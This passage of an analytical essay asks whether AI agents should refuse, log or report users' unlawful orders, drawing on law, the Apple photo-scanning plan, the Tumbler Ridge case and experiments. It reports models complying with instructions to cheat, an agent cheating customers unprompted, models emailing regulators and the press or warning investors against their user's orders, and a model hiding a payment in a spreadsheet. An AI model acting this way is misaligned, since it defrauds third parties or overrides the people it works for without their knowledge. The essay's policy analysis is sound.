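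Courts protect a refusal mainly because of the harm the order would do to other people or to the public, and that harm is the same when the order goes to a machine. If a landlord illegally orders a tenant's electricity cut off, the tenant loses power whether a caretaker or software carries out the order.

If the neutralist is right that AI agents have neither fear nor conscience, that may even be a reason to build refusals in. O'Keefe and colleagues compare an AI henchman to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because of what may happen to him if he breaks it. The henchman cares only about what may happen to its principal. They propose designing agents to behave like someone who accepts legal rules as a guide to conduct, an attitude the philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the "internal point of view". For this purpose, it doesn't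 matter whether the agent really has a point of view.

The law already places duties on things that have no conscience. A corporation cannot feel guilt or go to prison, but states charter corporations only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve one that repeatedly breaks the law. Directors who deliberately cause a company to break the law violate their own duties to it. A neutralist could answer that a corporation acts through people, who have consciences and can go to prison. That is true, but it becomes less reassuring as companies replace those people with AI agents.

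All this shows that a being can have good reason to refuse even if it has nothing to lose. It does not by itself require a manufacturer to build an agent that refuses, because the duties in these cases fall on people and companies.

### Duties without personhood

Current law directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates corporations or protects animals. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose treating AI agents as "legal actors", which have duties but not necessarily rights. The law would have to recognise an agent's actions as the agent's own, and then impose duties on it. They note that rights and duties often don't go together, as with a young child, who has many rights and few duties. They acknowledge that slavery is the troubling precedent for duties without rights, and firmly reject it as a model. It also makes them wonder whether people could deny rights to AI agents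 indefinitely.

They also address the objection that an AI is a tool. They agree that when somebody is stabbed, we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that its owner was about to commit murder and retract its blade, it would seem reasonable to require it to do so.

The example makes a persuasive case for the retracting blade, but a weaker one for the new legal category. A law on retracting knives would presumably apply to the people who make and sell them. Similarly, a legislature could require companies to make their agents refuse certain orders without pretending that the agents have duties. O'Keefe and colleagues also want developers and users to have duties. The new category adds a standard for judging the agent's conduct directly, which would help when no human chose the unlawful act.

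Another difficulty is that many offences, like fraud, require a state of mind that software may not have. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways around this:

- A court could infer an agent's knowledge or intent from circumstances, as juries do with people. It might presume, for instance, that an agent knows any information that somebody has entered into it.
- It could look at the reasoning that the agent wrote out before acting, although such reasoning is not always an accurate record of why a model did something.
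- Researchers may eventually be able to examine a model's internal workings for signs that it foresaw a result and treated it as desirable.
- A legislature could leave out the mental element and simply forbid agents to make false or misleading statements in order to obtain someone's property. O'Keefe and colleagues would mark the name of this offence with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human version.

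The last option suits a designer best, because a designer needs to know what the agent must not do, not whether it would be morally guilty. But intent requirements protect people who make honest mistakes, and an agent that had to avoid every false statement might refuse to send a genuine invoice in case a figure was wrong. O'Keefe and colleagues partly address this problem by suggesting that an agent should be at fault only if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

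### People and machines asked to cheat

If a human helper's willingness to refuse really constrains principals, people should carry out dishonest orders less often than machines do. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this in thirteen experiments.

The researchers first studied the people giving the orders. In one experiment, 597 participants reported ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Among those who delegated the reports to a program, about 75 per cent were honest when they had to write an explicit rule for each number on the die, compared with about 50 per cent when they chose examples to train the program on, and about 15 per cent when they only had to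 turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did showed much the same pattern.

These results support a limit on illegal means, because most people who wanted a little extra money were willing to set a goal and let the program lie for them.

Köbis and colleagues then compared human and machine helpers. They asked 390 people, the principals, to write instructions in ordinary language telling a human or machine helper how to report the rolls. They recruited 975 others as the human helpers and paid them for following the instructions. The principals did not ask machines to cheat noticeably more often than they asked people. But when a principal wanted the helper to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79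 per cent of the time. Many of the human helpers reported the rolls honestly, even though it cost them money.

In a tax version of the experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35 per cent of which went to the Red Cross as a tax. This time principals asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people, telling machines to declare 82.9 per cent of income on average and people 85.0 per cent. The machines were less compliant than in the dice task, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar offence. They still obeyed about 60 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, while people obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent across the two tasks.

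Warnings reduced the machines' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked less well than an explicit ban on misreporting, which worked best when the researchers added it to the end of the principal's message. That is discouraging for developers, who cannot write a separate ban for every dishonest task a customer might think of.

The stakes were tiny and lying about a die roll is not a crime, so the results are a poor guide to how often agents would commit real offences. But because no crime was involved, fear of prison cannot explain why so many people refused, and something like conscience probably does. People were still far from a perfect check, since a quarter or more of the instructions to cheat succeeded.

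All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave very differently. The evidence on recent models is mixed and comes from other kinds of tasks. The models in *Blind Refusal* often refused to break rules on request, but the agent in Andon Labs' vending-machine test cheated its customers without being told to.

### The role developers give their models

Two leading developers have compared their models to employees. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how Claude should behave, tells Claude to treat a business that deploys it as a "relatively (but not unconditionally) trusted" employer. Claude should follow reasonable instructions without asking for reasons, as an employee would, but may decline as a conscientious objector if an instruction raises serious ethical or legal concerns. Anthropic admits that the comparison is imperfect, since Claude receives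 no pay and cannot resign as a person can.

The constitution lists the rule of law among many values Claude should weigh, rather than simply telling it to obey the law, and suggests asking what a highly ethical professional would do in its place. This gives Claude a lawyer's discretion to decline work as well as an employee's. Anthropic also observes that people who seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and wants Claude to refuse to help with such efforts, as some of those soldiers and officials would have. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar argument about agents in government.

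The first version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, published in 2024, compared the assistant to "a talented, high-integrity employee". Versions from 2025 rank instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules above those of developers and users. One of OpenAI's rules forbids the assistant from engaging in illegal activity, whoever asks. This ban is closer to the lawful-instructions rule than Anthropic's approach is.

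O'Keefe and colleagues take such instructions as a sign that AI companies already consider law-following agents a reasonable goal. But a company can rewrite its own policies, while an employer cannot rewrite the criminal law that binds its staff. Both documents also give the developer the final say over much more than illegal orders. Someone who objects to outside control could accept the employee comparison and still ask why the developer, as the staffing agency, should have so much authority over a worker he is paying for.

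### What a human helper would do with the orders

The reader with the locked e-book might employ an assistant and ask him to remove the lock. If she is blind and the lock blocks her screen-reading software, a copyright exemption may make the order lawful, and he should then do as she asks. Otherwise he may refuse, because bypassing the lock is generally unlawful. But if she fired him for refusing, Tameny might not protect him, because breaking a lock for private use without seeking financial gain is usually a civil matter rather than a crime.

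A shop that offered to remove locks for the public would face more legal risk than the assistant, and a hosted agent with millions of customers is more like the shop. This comparison gives a provider some reason to refuse the order, but it's a weak reason to require every locally run agent to refuse it too.

In New York, a caretaker who intentionally helps a landlord force out an occupant unlawfully by cutting off essential services could go to jail. This has been a misdemeanour since 2019, for the landlord and for anyone who intentionally helps. Even if the caretaker only has to throw a switch, just as an AI agent would only have to send one command, he is still legally required to refuse. If the landlord replaces him with an agent that obeys, the landlord is still liable, but there is no longer a second person who would break the law by carrying out the order. Building the agent to refuse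 would restore the check that the caretaker's liability provided.

A bookkeeper who knowingly wrote the forger's false invoices would commit fraud along with him, and an outside accountant who did so could also lose his licence. O'Keefe and colleagues' rule against false statements made to obtain property would cover an AI agent that wrote the invoices, and applying it would not require deciding what the agent intended. At present the forger's liability is the same whether he uses a bookkeeper or an agent. But with an obedient agent, he does not have to find a bookkeeper who is willing to risk prison for him.

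## Refusing, monitoring and reporting

A bookkeeper who won't forge an invoice can simply hand the papers back. She could also keep a copy or telephone the police. Someone who complains that an AI agent "polices" its owner might mean any of these things. Police officers look for offences, stop people from committing them and bring offenders to court. An agent that only declines an order makes the offence a little harder to commit, since its owner has to manage without its help, but it doesn't look for offences or bring anyone to court.

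### Six responses to an order that looks unlawful

The table ranks the possible responses by how far they intrude on the user, starting with the mildest.

| Response | Which claim it breaches | What the agent or its provider must know | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | None | The order | A few seconds' annoyance |
| Ask for confirmation | None, if the user's word is enough | The order and a fact or two | A short delay |
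| Decline | No refusal | The order and what the agent already knows about the job | One task, which the user may do himself or take elsewhere |
| Keep a record | No reporting, if anyone but the owner can read it | Who gave the order, and when | Private details that a thief or a court may later obtain |
| Suspend the account | No outside control, and no refusal as well | A history that links orders to one person | Every lawful use he had for the agent |
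| Tell the authorities | No reporting | His identity, and usually his whereabouts and intentions | A police investigation, which an apology cannot undo |

Users may find a refusal more irritating than a record, because they may never learn of the record. But they can respond to a refusal by arguing or going elsewhere, and they can do nothing about a record they don't know exists. An agent can warn, ask or decline without knowing who is giving the order. The other three responses in the table require more information, because they only work if somebody connects the order to a person and remembers it.

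### What false alarms cost

Mistakes are common whenever a system looks for something rare. In a hypothetical example, people send an agent a million requests, and one in a thousand is unlawful. The agent recognises 90 per cent of the unlawful requests and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the lawful ones.

Suppose an agent receives a million requests, 1,000 of them unlawful. It catches 900 of the unlawful requests and wrongly flags 9,990 of the lawful ones. About eleven of every twelve alarms are false, even though the agent correctly clears 99 per cent of lawful requests.

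If the agent responds by refusing, and each wrong refusal wastes ten minutes, innocent users lose 1,665 hours in total, or a little under two hours for each unlawful request it refuses. Many people would accept that loss to stop a fraud. If the agent instead reports every alarm to the police, and each wrong report takes up twenty hours of an innocent person's time in interviews and legal advice, the total rises to 199,800 hours, or 222 for each correct report.

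Some mistakes take more than twenty hours to put right. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google still would not give the account back, as *The New York Times* reported the following year.

Human reviewers could remove most of the errors. If they dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms and passed on 90 per cent of the true ones, the police would receive about 100 wrong reports and 810 correct ones, and innocent people would lose about 2,000 hours. But the reviewers would have to read almost 10,000 lawful conversations, which would make reporting more intrusive as well as more accurate.

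The ratio is much worse for the gravest crimes, because they are rarer. If one request in a million came from somebody planning a murder, the same system would report about a hundred innocent people to the police for every dangerous one. Reporting might still be worthwhile, since preventing a murder matters far more than preventing a forgery. But with so many false reports, a company can't defend a reporting scheme just by pointing out how serious the crime is.

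### Apple's plan to scan photographs

In August 2021 Apple announced a scheme that would have made people's own phones help report them. It was meant to find known pictures of child sexual abuse among the photographs that customers uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage. Other companies looked for such pictures on their own servers. Apple (2021) described a system in which the phone would do the first part of the work:

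1. Child-safety organisations would supply perceptual hashes of known abuse images. The hashes that Schoen wrote about change if anyone alters the file, but a perceptual hash survives resizing and cropping.
2. Apple would keep only those hashes that came from at least two organisations under different governments, and would install them in encrypted form with the phone's operating system.
3. When the phone uploaded a photograph, it would compare the photograph's hash with the list and attach the result in an encrypted "safety voucher". The phone itself could not read the result.
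4. Apple's servers could open an account's matching vouchers only after the number of matches passed a threshold, initially 30.
5. Apple's staff would then look at low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. If these showed abuse, Apple would close the account and report it to a child-safety organisation that works with the police.

Apple tested the matching on 100 million innocent photographs and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and chose the threshold so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account was below one in a trillion. An AI agent could not come close to that error rate, because it has to judge whether an order it has never seen before is fraudulent, whereas Apple was comparing pictures with a list.

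The scheme's critics worried less about wrong matches than about what else the software might look for. Fourteen security researchers pointed out in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) that antivirus programs also inspect people's files, but to protect the user, while this kind of scanning "acts against the user". Only a policy decision would limit the scanning to abuse images. Governments could demand that it also search for terrorist material or political dissent, and software updates could extend it from pictures to text, which is much harder to judge. Europol, the EU's police agency, was using a list of about 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns, and the researchers expected that a similar list on everyone's phone would flag hunters and novelists. They also feared that hackers or abusive partners would find ways to exploit the software.

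Apple had promised to refuse any request to search for other material, and had designed the list so that outside auditors could check it. The researchers thought Apple had done its best, "using some of the top talent in security and cryptography", but had still not produced a trustworthy system.

Two senior British intelligence officials disagreed. Their paper, *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022), argues that scanning on the device can also serve users, for example by protecting them from abuse images that strangers send or warning a child who is about to share a picture of herself. The officials thought the risks were not new and did not justify ruling out scanning in every setting. Their examples are persuasive, but most involve blocking or warning, which a phone can do without reporting anything to anyone.

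Apple paused the plan after a month and abandoned it in December 2022, telling AppleInsider that "children can be protected without companies combing through personal data". It gave its reasons in a letter the following August, which Pitz reprints in full in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning for one type of content "opens the door for bulk surveillance". He asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured such a tool to look for political activity, a concern Apple had tried to allay two years earlier in a fourteen-page document.

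Apple kept another feature it had announced at the same time. It warns a child who is about to view or send a nude picture in Apple's Messages app and asks whether to continue. The first design could also notify the parents of a child under 13 who went ahead, but it sent no report to Apple or the police. Apple has since extended the feature to video and switched it on by default for children. Both features used software on the phone to inspect private pictures, but Apple had to abandon only the one that could lead to a report outside the family.

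### Models that contacted outsiders

Apple's phones would have reported people by design, but AI models have also tried to report people without being designed to. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented drug company, with access to its documents and email. The model's instructions included "act boldly in service of your values". While answering a simple, loosely related question, it found evidence that executives planned to hide 55 serious adverse events in a clinical trial. It emailed two government agencies and copied in a news organisation before the simulated user could step in.

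Anthropic thought such reporting was "perhaps appropriate in principle" but warned that it could misfire if the agent had incomplete or misleading information. It also stressed that the behaviour had appeared only in tests where the model was instructed to take the initiative and had unusually broad access to tools.

Later tests confirmed a real danger that models would report harmless conduct. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced a tool for auditing models, in which one AI system invents a workplace and plays the people in it while another works there. In experiments on reporting, the researchers planted signs of wrongdoing in the files and gave the models ordinary goals such as "protect shareholder interests". How likely the models were to report depended on how serious the wrongdoing was, whether the organisation's leaders were involved and how much freedom the models had. But some tried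 to report organisations for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic suspected they were partly responding to the way the story was set up, and concluded that reporting was "not generally appropriate behavior for current AI systems".

A model that can mistake clean water for pollution will also make poor decisions about refusing. But if it refuses by mistake, somebody has to empty the tank himself, whereas if it emails a regulator and a newspaper by mistake, the company may spend months explaining that it did nothing wrong.

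Newer models are still inconsistent. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the simulated laptop of Marcus, a founder who is closing his company. Marcus has paid himself $35,000 from its funds and wants to send the investors a notice saying that $180,000 is left to share out. His lawyer has told him not to send any figure until she approves it. In one run, the model sent the notice to eleven investors and later, at Marcus's request, edited a spreadsheet so that the payment no longer appeared. It refused only when he asked for false board minutes. In another run, it refused to send the notice. In yet another, it sent the notice, found stronger evidence of fraud, told the lawyer, and warned the investors after Marcus had ordered it to stop.

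The researchers were looking for failures, so these runs do not show how often a real user would meet one. Still, given much the same task, one model at different times complied, refused and reported. The reporting is the hardest to judge. Telling the lawyer was arguably right, since she was responsible for the figure. Simply refusing would also have left the investors exposed, because Marcus could have sent the notice himself. That is the best reason for wanting an agent to report, and it gets stronger as the threatened harm gets worse.

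### Tumbler Ridge and OpenAI's referral rules

On February 10, 2026, an eighteen-year-old killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Canadian police. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June without telling the police.

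O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had flagged the account, and human reviewers banned it. They also considered referring it to the police, but did not find "credible and imminent planning" of violence, OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The suspect had also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

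By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring users to police. Reviewers could now refer a user who had not mentioned a target, method or time if they thought there might be a risk of imminent violence, and experts in mental health and behaviour helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She dated the change to "several months ago", and Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* says the company did not answer when asked for a more exact date. OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

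Canadian ministers wanted more from OpenAI. The AI minister said he had seen no detailed plan, and the justice minister threatened legislation, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. In September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The province's attorney general said the company would not hand over the conversations, as quoted in Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). In October OpenAI challenged an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

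Without seeing the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers made an unreasonable decision or a reasonable one that turned out terribly, and no one can know what the police would have done with a referral more than seven months before the attack. The looser criteria will probably flag more dangerous people, but also more harmless ones, such as people writing thrillers. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, made this point in CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), comparing such systems to no-fly lists that have barred innocent travellers.

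He also said that a company that wants to detect dangerous users has to build a separate system for it, because a chatbot is "just literally having the conversation". OpenAI had built one. Whatever ChatGPT said to the suspect, other software flagged the account and people decided what to do about it. In this kind of arrangement, the provider informs on users, and it could monitor them just as closely if the model obeyed every order.

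Most of these referrals are voluntary. Other developers' privacy policies generally also let them disclose data in an emergency, and American law permits communications companies to do so when someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The main exception is child sexual abuse images, which American providers must report if they find them, as Abelson and colleagues note, though the law does not make them search. Facebook alone reported more than 20 million suspected cases in the United States in 2020. The researchers could find no proper statistics on how many of these reports led to an investigation or a conviction, so the number of mistaken reports was unknown.

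### When people must keep quiet and when they must speak

Human helpers who must refuse to commit a crime rarely have to report one, and professionals often have a duty to say nothing. In most American states, for example, a bookkeeper who declines to forge an invoice has no general duty to tell the police.

Lawyers must refuse to help with a fraud, but they also have one of the strictest duties of confidentiality. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer may reveal what a client told her if necessary to prevent someone's death or serious injury, or to prevent a fraud that would cause substantial financial loss and that the client is using her services to commit. These exceptions mostly permit disclosure rather than require it, although some states do require it to save a life. The rules separate refusing from reporting because clients who feared exposure would not ask for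 advice, including advice that might persuade them to obey the law. People who ask an AI agent whether a plan is legal need the same confidentiality.

Therapists have a stronger duty to speak. In 1969 a student at the University of California told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who finds that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her. The legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's new criteria go further, since its reviewers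 may refer someone who has named no victim.

Teachers and doctors must report suspected child abuse in every American state. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and the law forbids them to tell the customer. The banks' experience suggests that AI agents asked to report suspected fraud might report too much. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-transaction reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association, surveyed nineteen banks in 2018 and found that the authorities had typically followed up on about 4 per cent of their reports. Banks want lighter rules, and a report can be useful without a follow-up, but a bank that can be fined for failing to report has a strong incentive to report too much.

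Each of these reporting duties covers a particular kind of harm, and legislatures or courts imposed them on people with relevant training. None of them follows from the duty to refuse. An AI agent that refuses illegal orders and keeps its principal's confidences would be in much the same position as most human helpers.

### Whether refusal requires surveillance

A sceptic may accept this distinction in principle and doubt that it would survive in practice. The argument runs:

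1. People whose orders an agent refuses can reword them, split them into innocent-looking parts or open another account.
2. A provider can detect this only by comparing orders over time.
3. To compare them, it must record who asked for what.
4. So refusals that work across millions of users require monitoring.

The first premise is clearly true. The Tumbler Ridge suspect used a second account despite a ban, and in the tests on cybersecurity students, changing a few words got help with some of the refused requests. The second and third premises are mostly true, though an agent on the owner's machine could compare his orders using a memory that only he can read.

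Whether refusing requires monitoring depends on what it means for refusals to "work". A caretaker's refusal to cut off a tenant's electricity is useful even if he doesn't follow the landlord around to make sure nobody else does it, because it delays the landlord and some landlords will give up. An agent can achieve as much by judging each order on its own and keeping no record of it. Monitoring becomes necessary only when the aim is to make a crime nearly impossible. That may be justified when somebody is assembling an attack on a power grid out of small requests, because a single success would be catastrophic, but it is excessive for forged invoices.

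Providers also need to know how often their agents wrongly refuse people. They can learn a good deal by testing agents with invented requests, as researchers already do, and from users who choose to appeal. A regulator could test an agent the same way before it goes on sale, without reading customers' conversations.

A deeper worry is that a software update could make any device that recognises unlawful orders report them too. Abelson and colleagues wrote that their analysis of scanning software applied whoever the software notified, even if it only asked the user to reconsider. They warned that "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them." This was a powerful argument against Apple's plan, because a phone has no need to examine its owner's photographs for crimes. But an AI agent has to read its owner's orders and files to do its job, whether or not it ever refuses,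 so an update could make an obedient agent report its owner just as easily.

The owner's protection comes from controlling what leaves his machine. An agent running locally on a computer with no internet connection can clearly refuse an order without informing on him. A user of a hosted agent has to rely on the provider, which receives every order whether or not the agent refuses it. The provider can promise not to flag refused orders for its staff and to delete them quickly. Deletion is the safer promise, because a company cannot hand over what it no longer has, and British Columbia's demands show that governments will ask for stored conversations after a disaster.

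### How far to go with each order

Reporting the farmer would be out of proportion to the pollution from one tractor, even if he wanted to remove the emissions control permanently. A record of readers who tried to unlock their e-books would mainly help publishers sue them.

If the agent refuses to cut the power because the landlord will not confirm that the flat is empty, he might throw the switch himself. A report to the police could perhaps prevent this. But the tenant will know within seconds that the power is off and will probably guess why, so she can call the police herself. The agent would be reporting something that might never happen.

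Of the four orders, the forger's is the best candidate for a report, because his victims may not notice for months. But if he is paid, the bank that receives the money can see both the payments and the customer, employs people to investigate the payments, and often already has a legal duty to report what they find.
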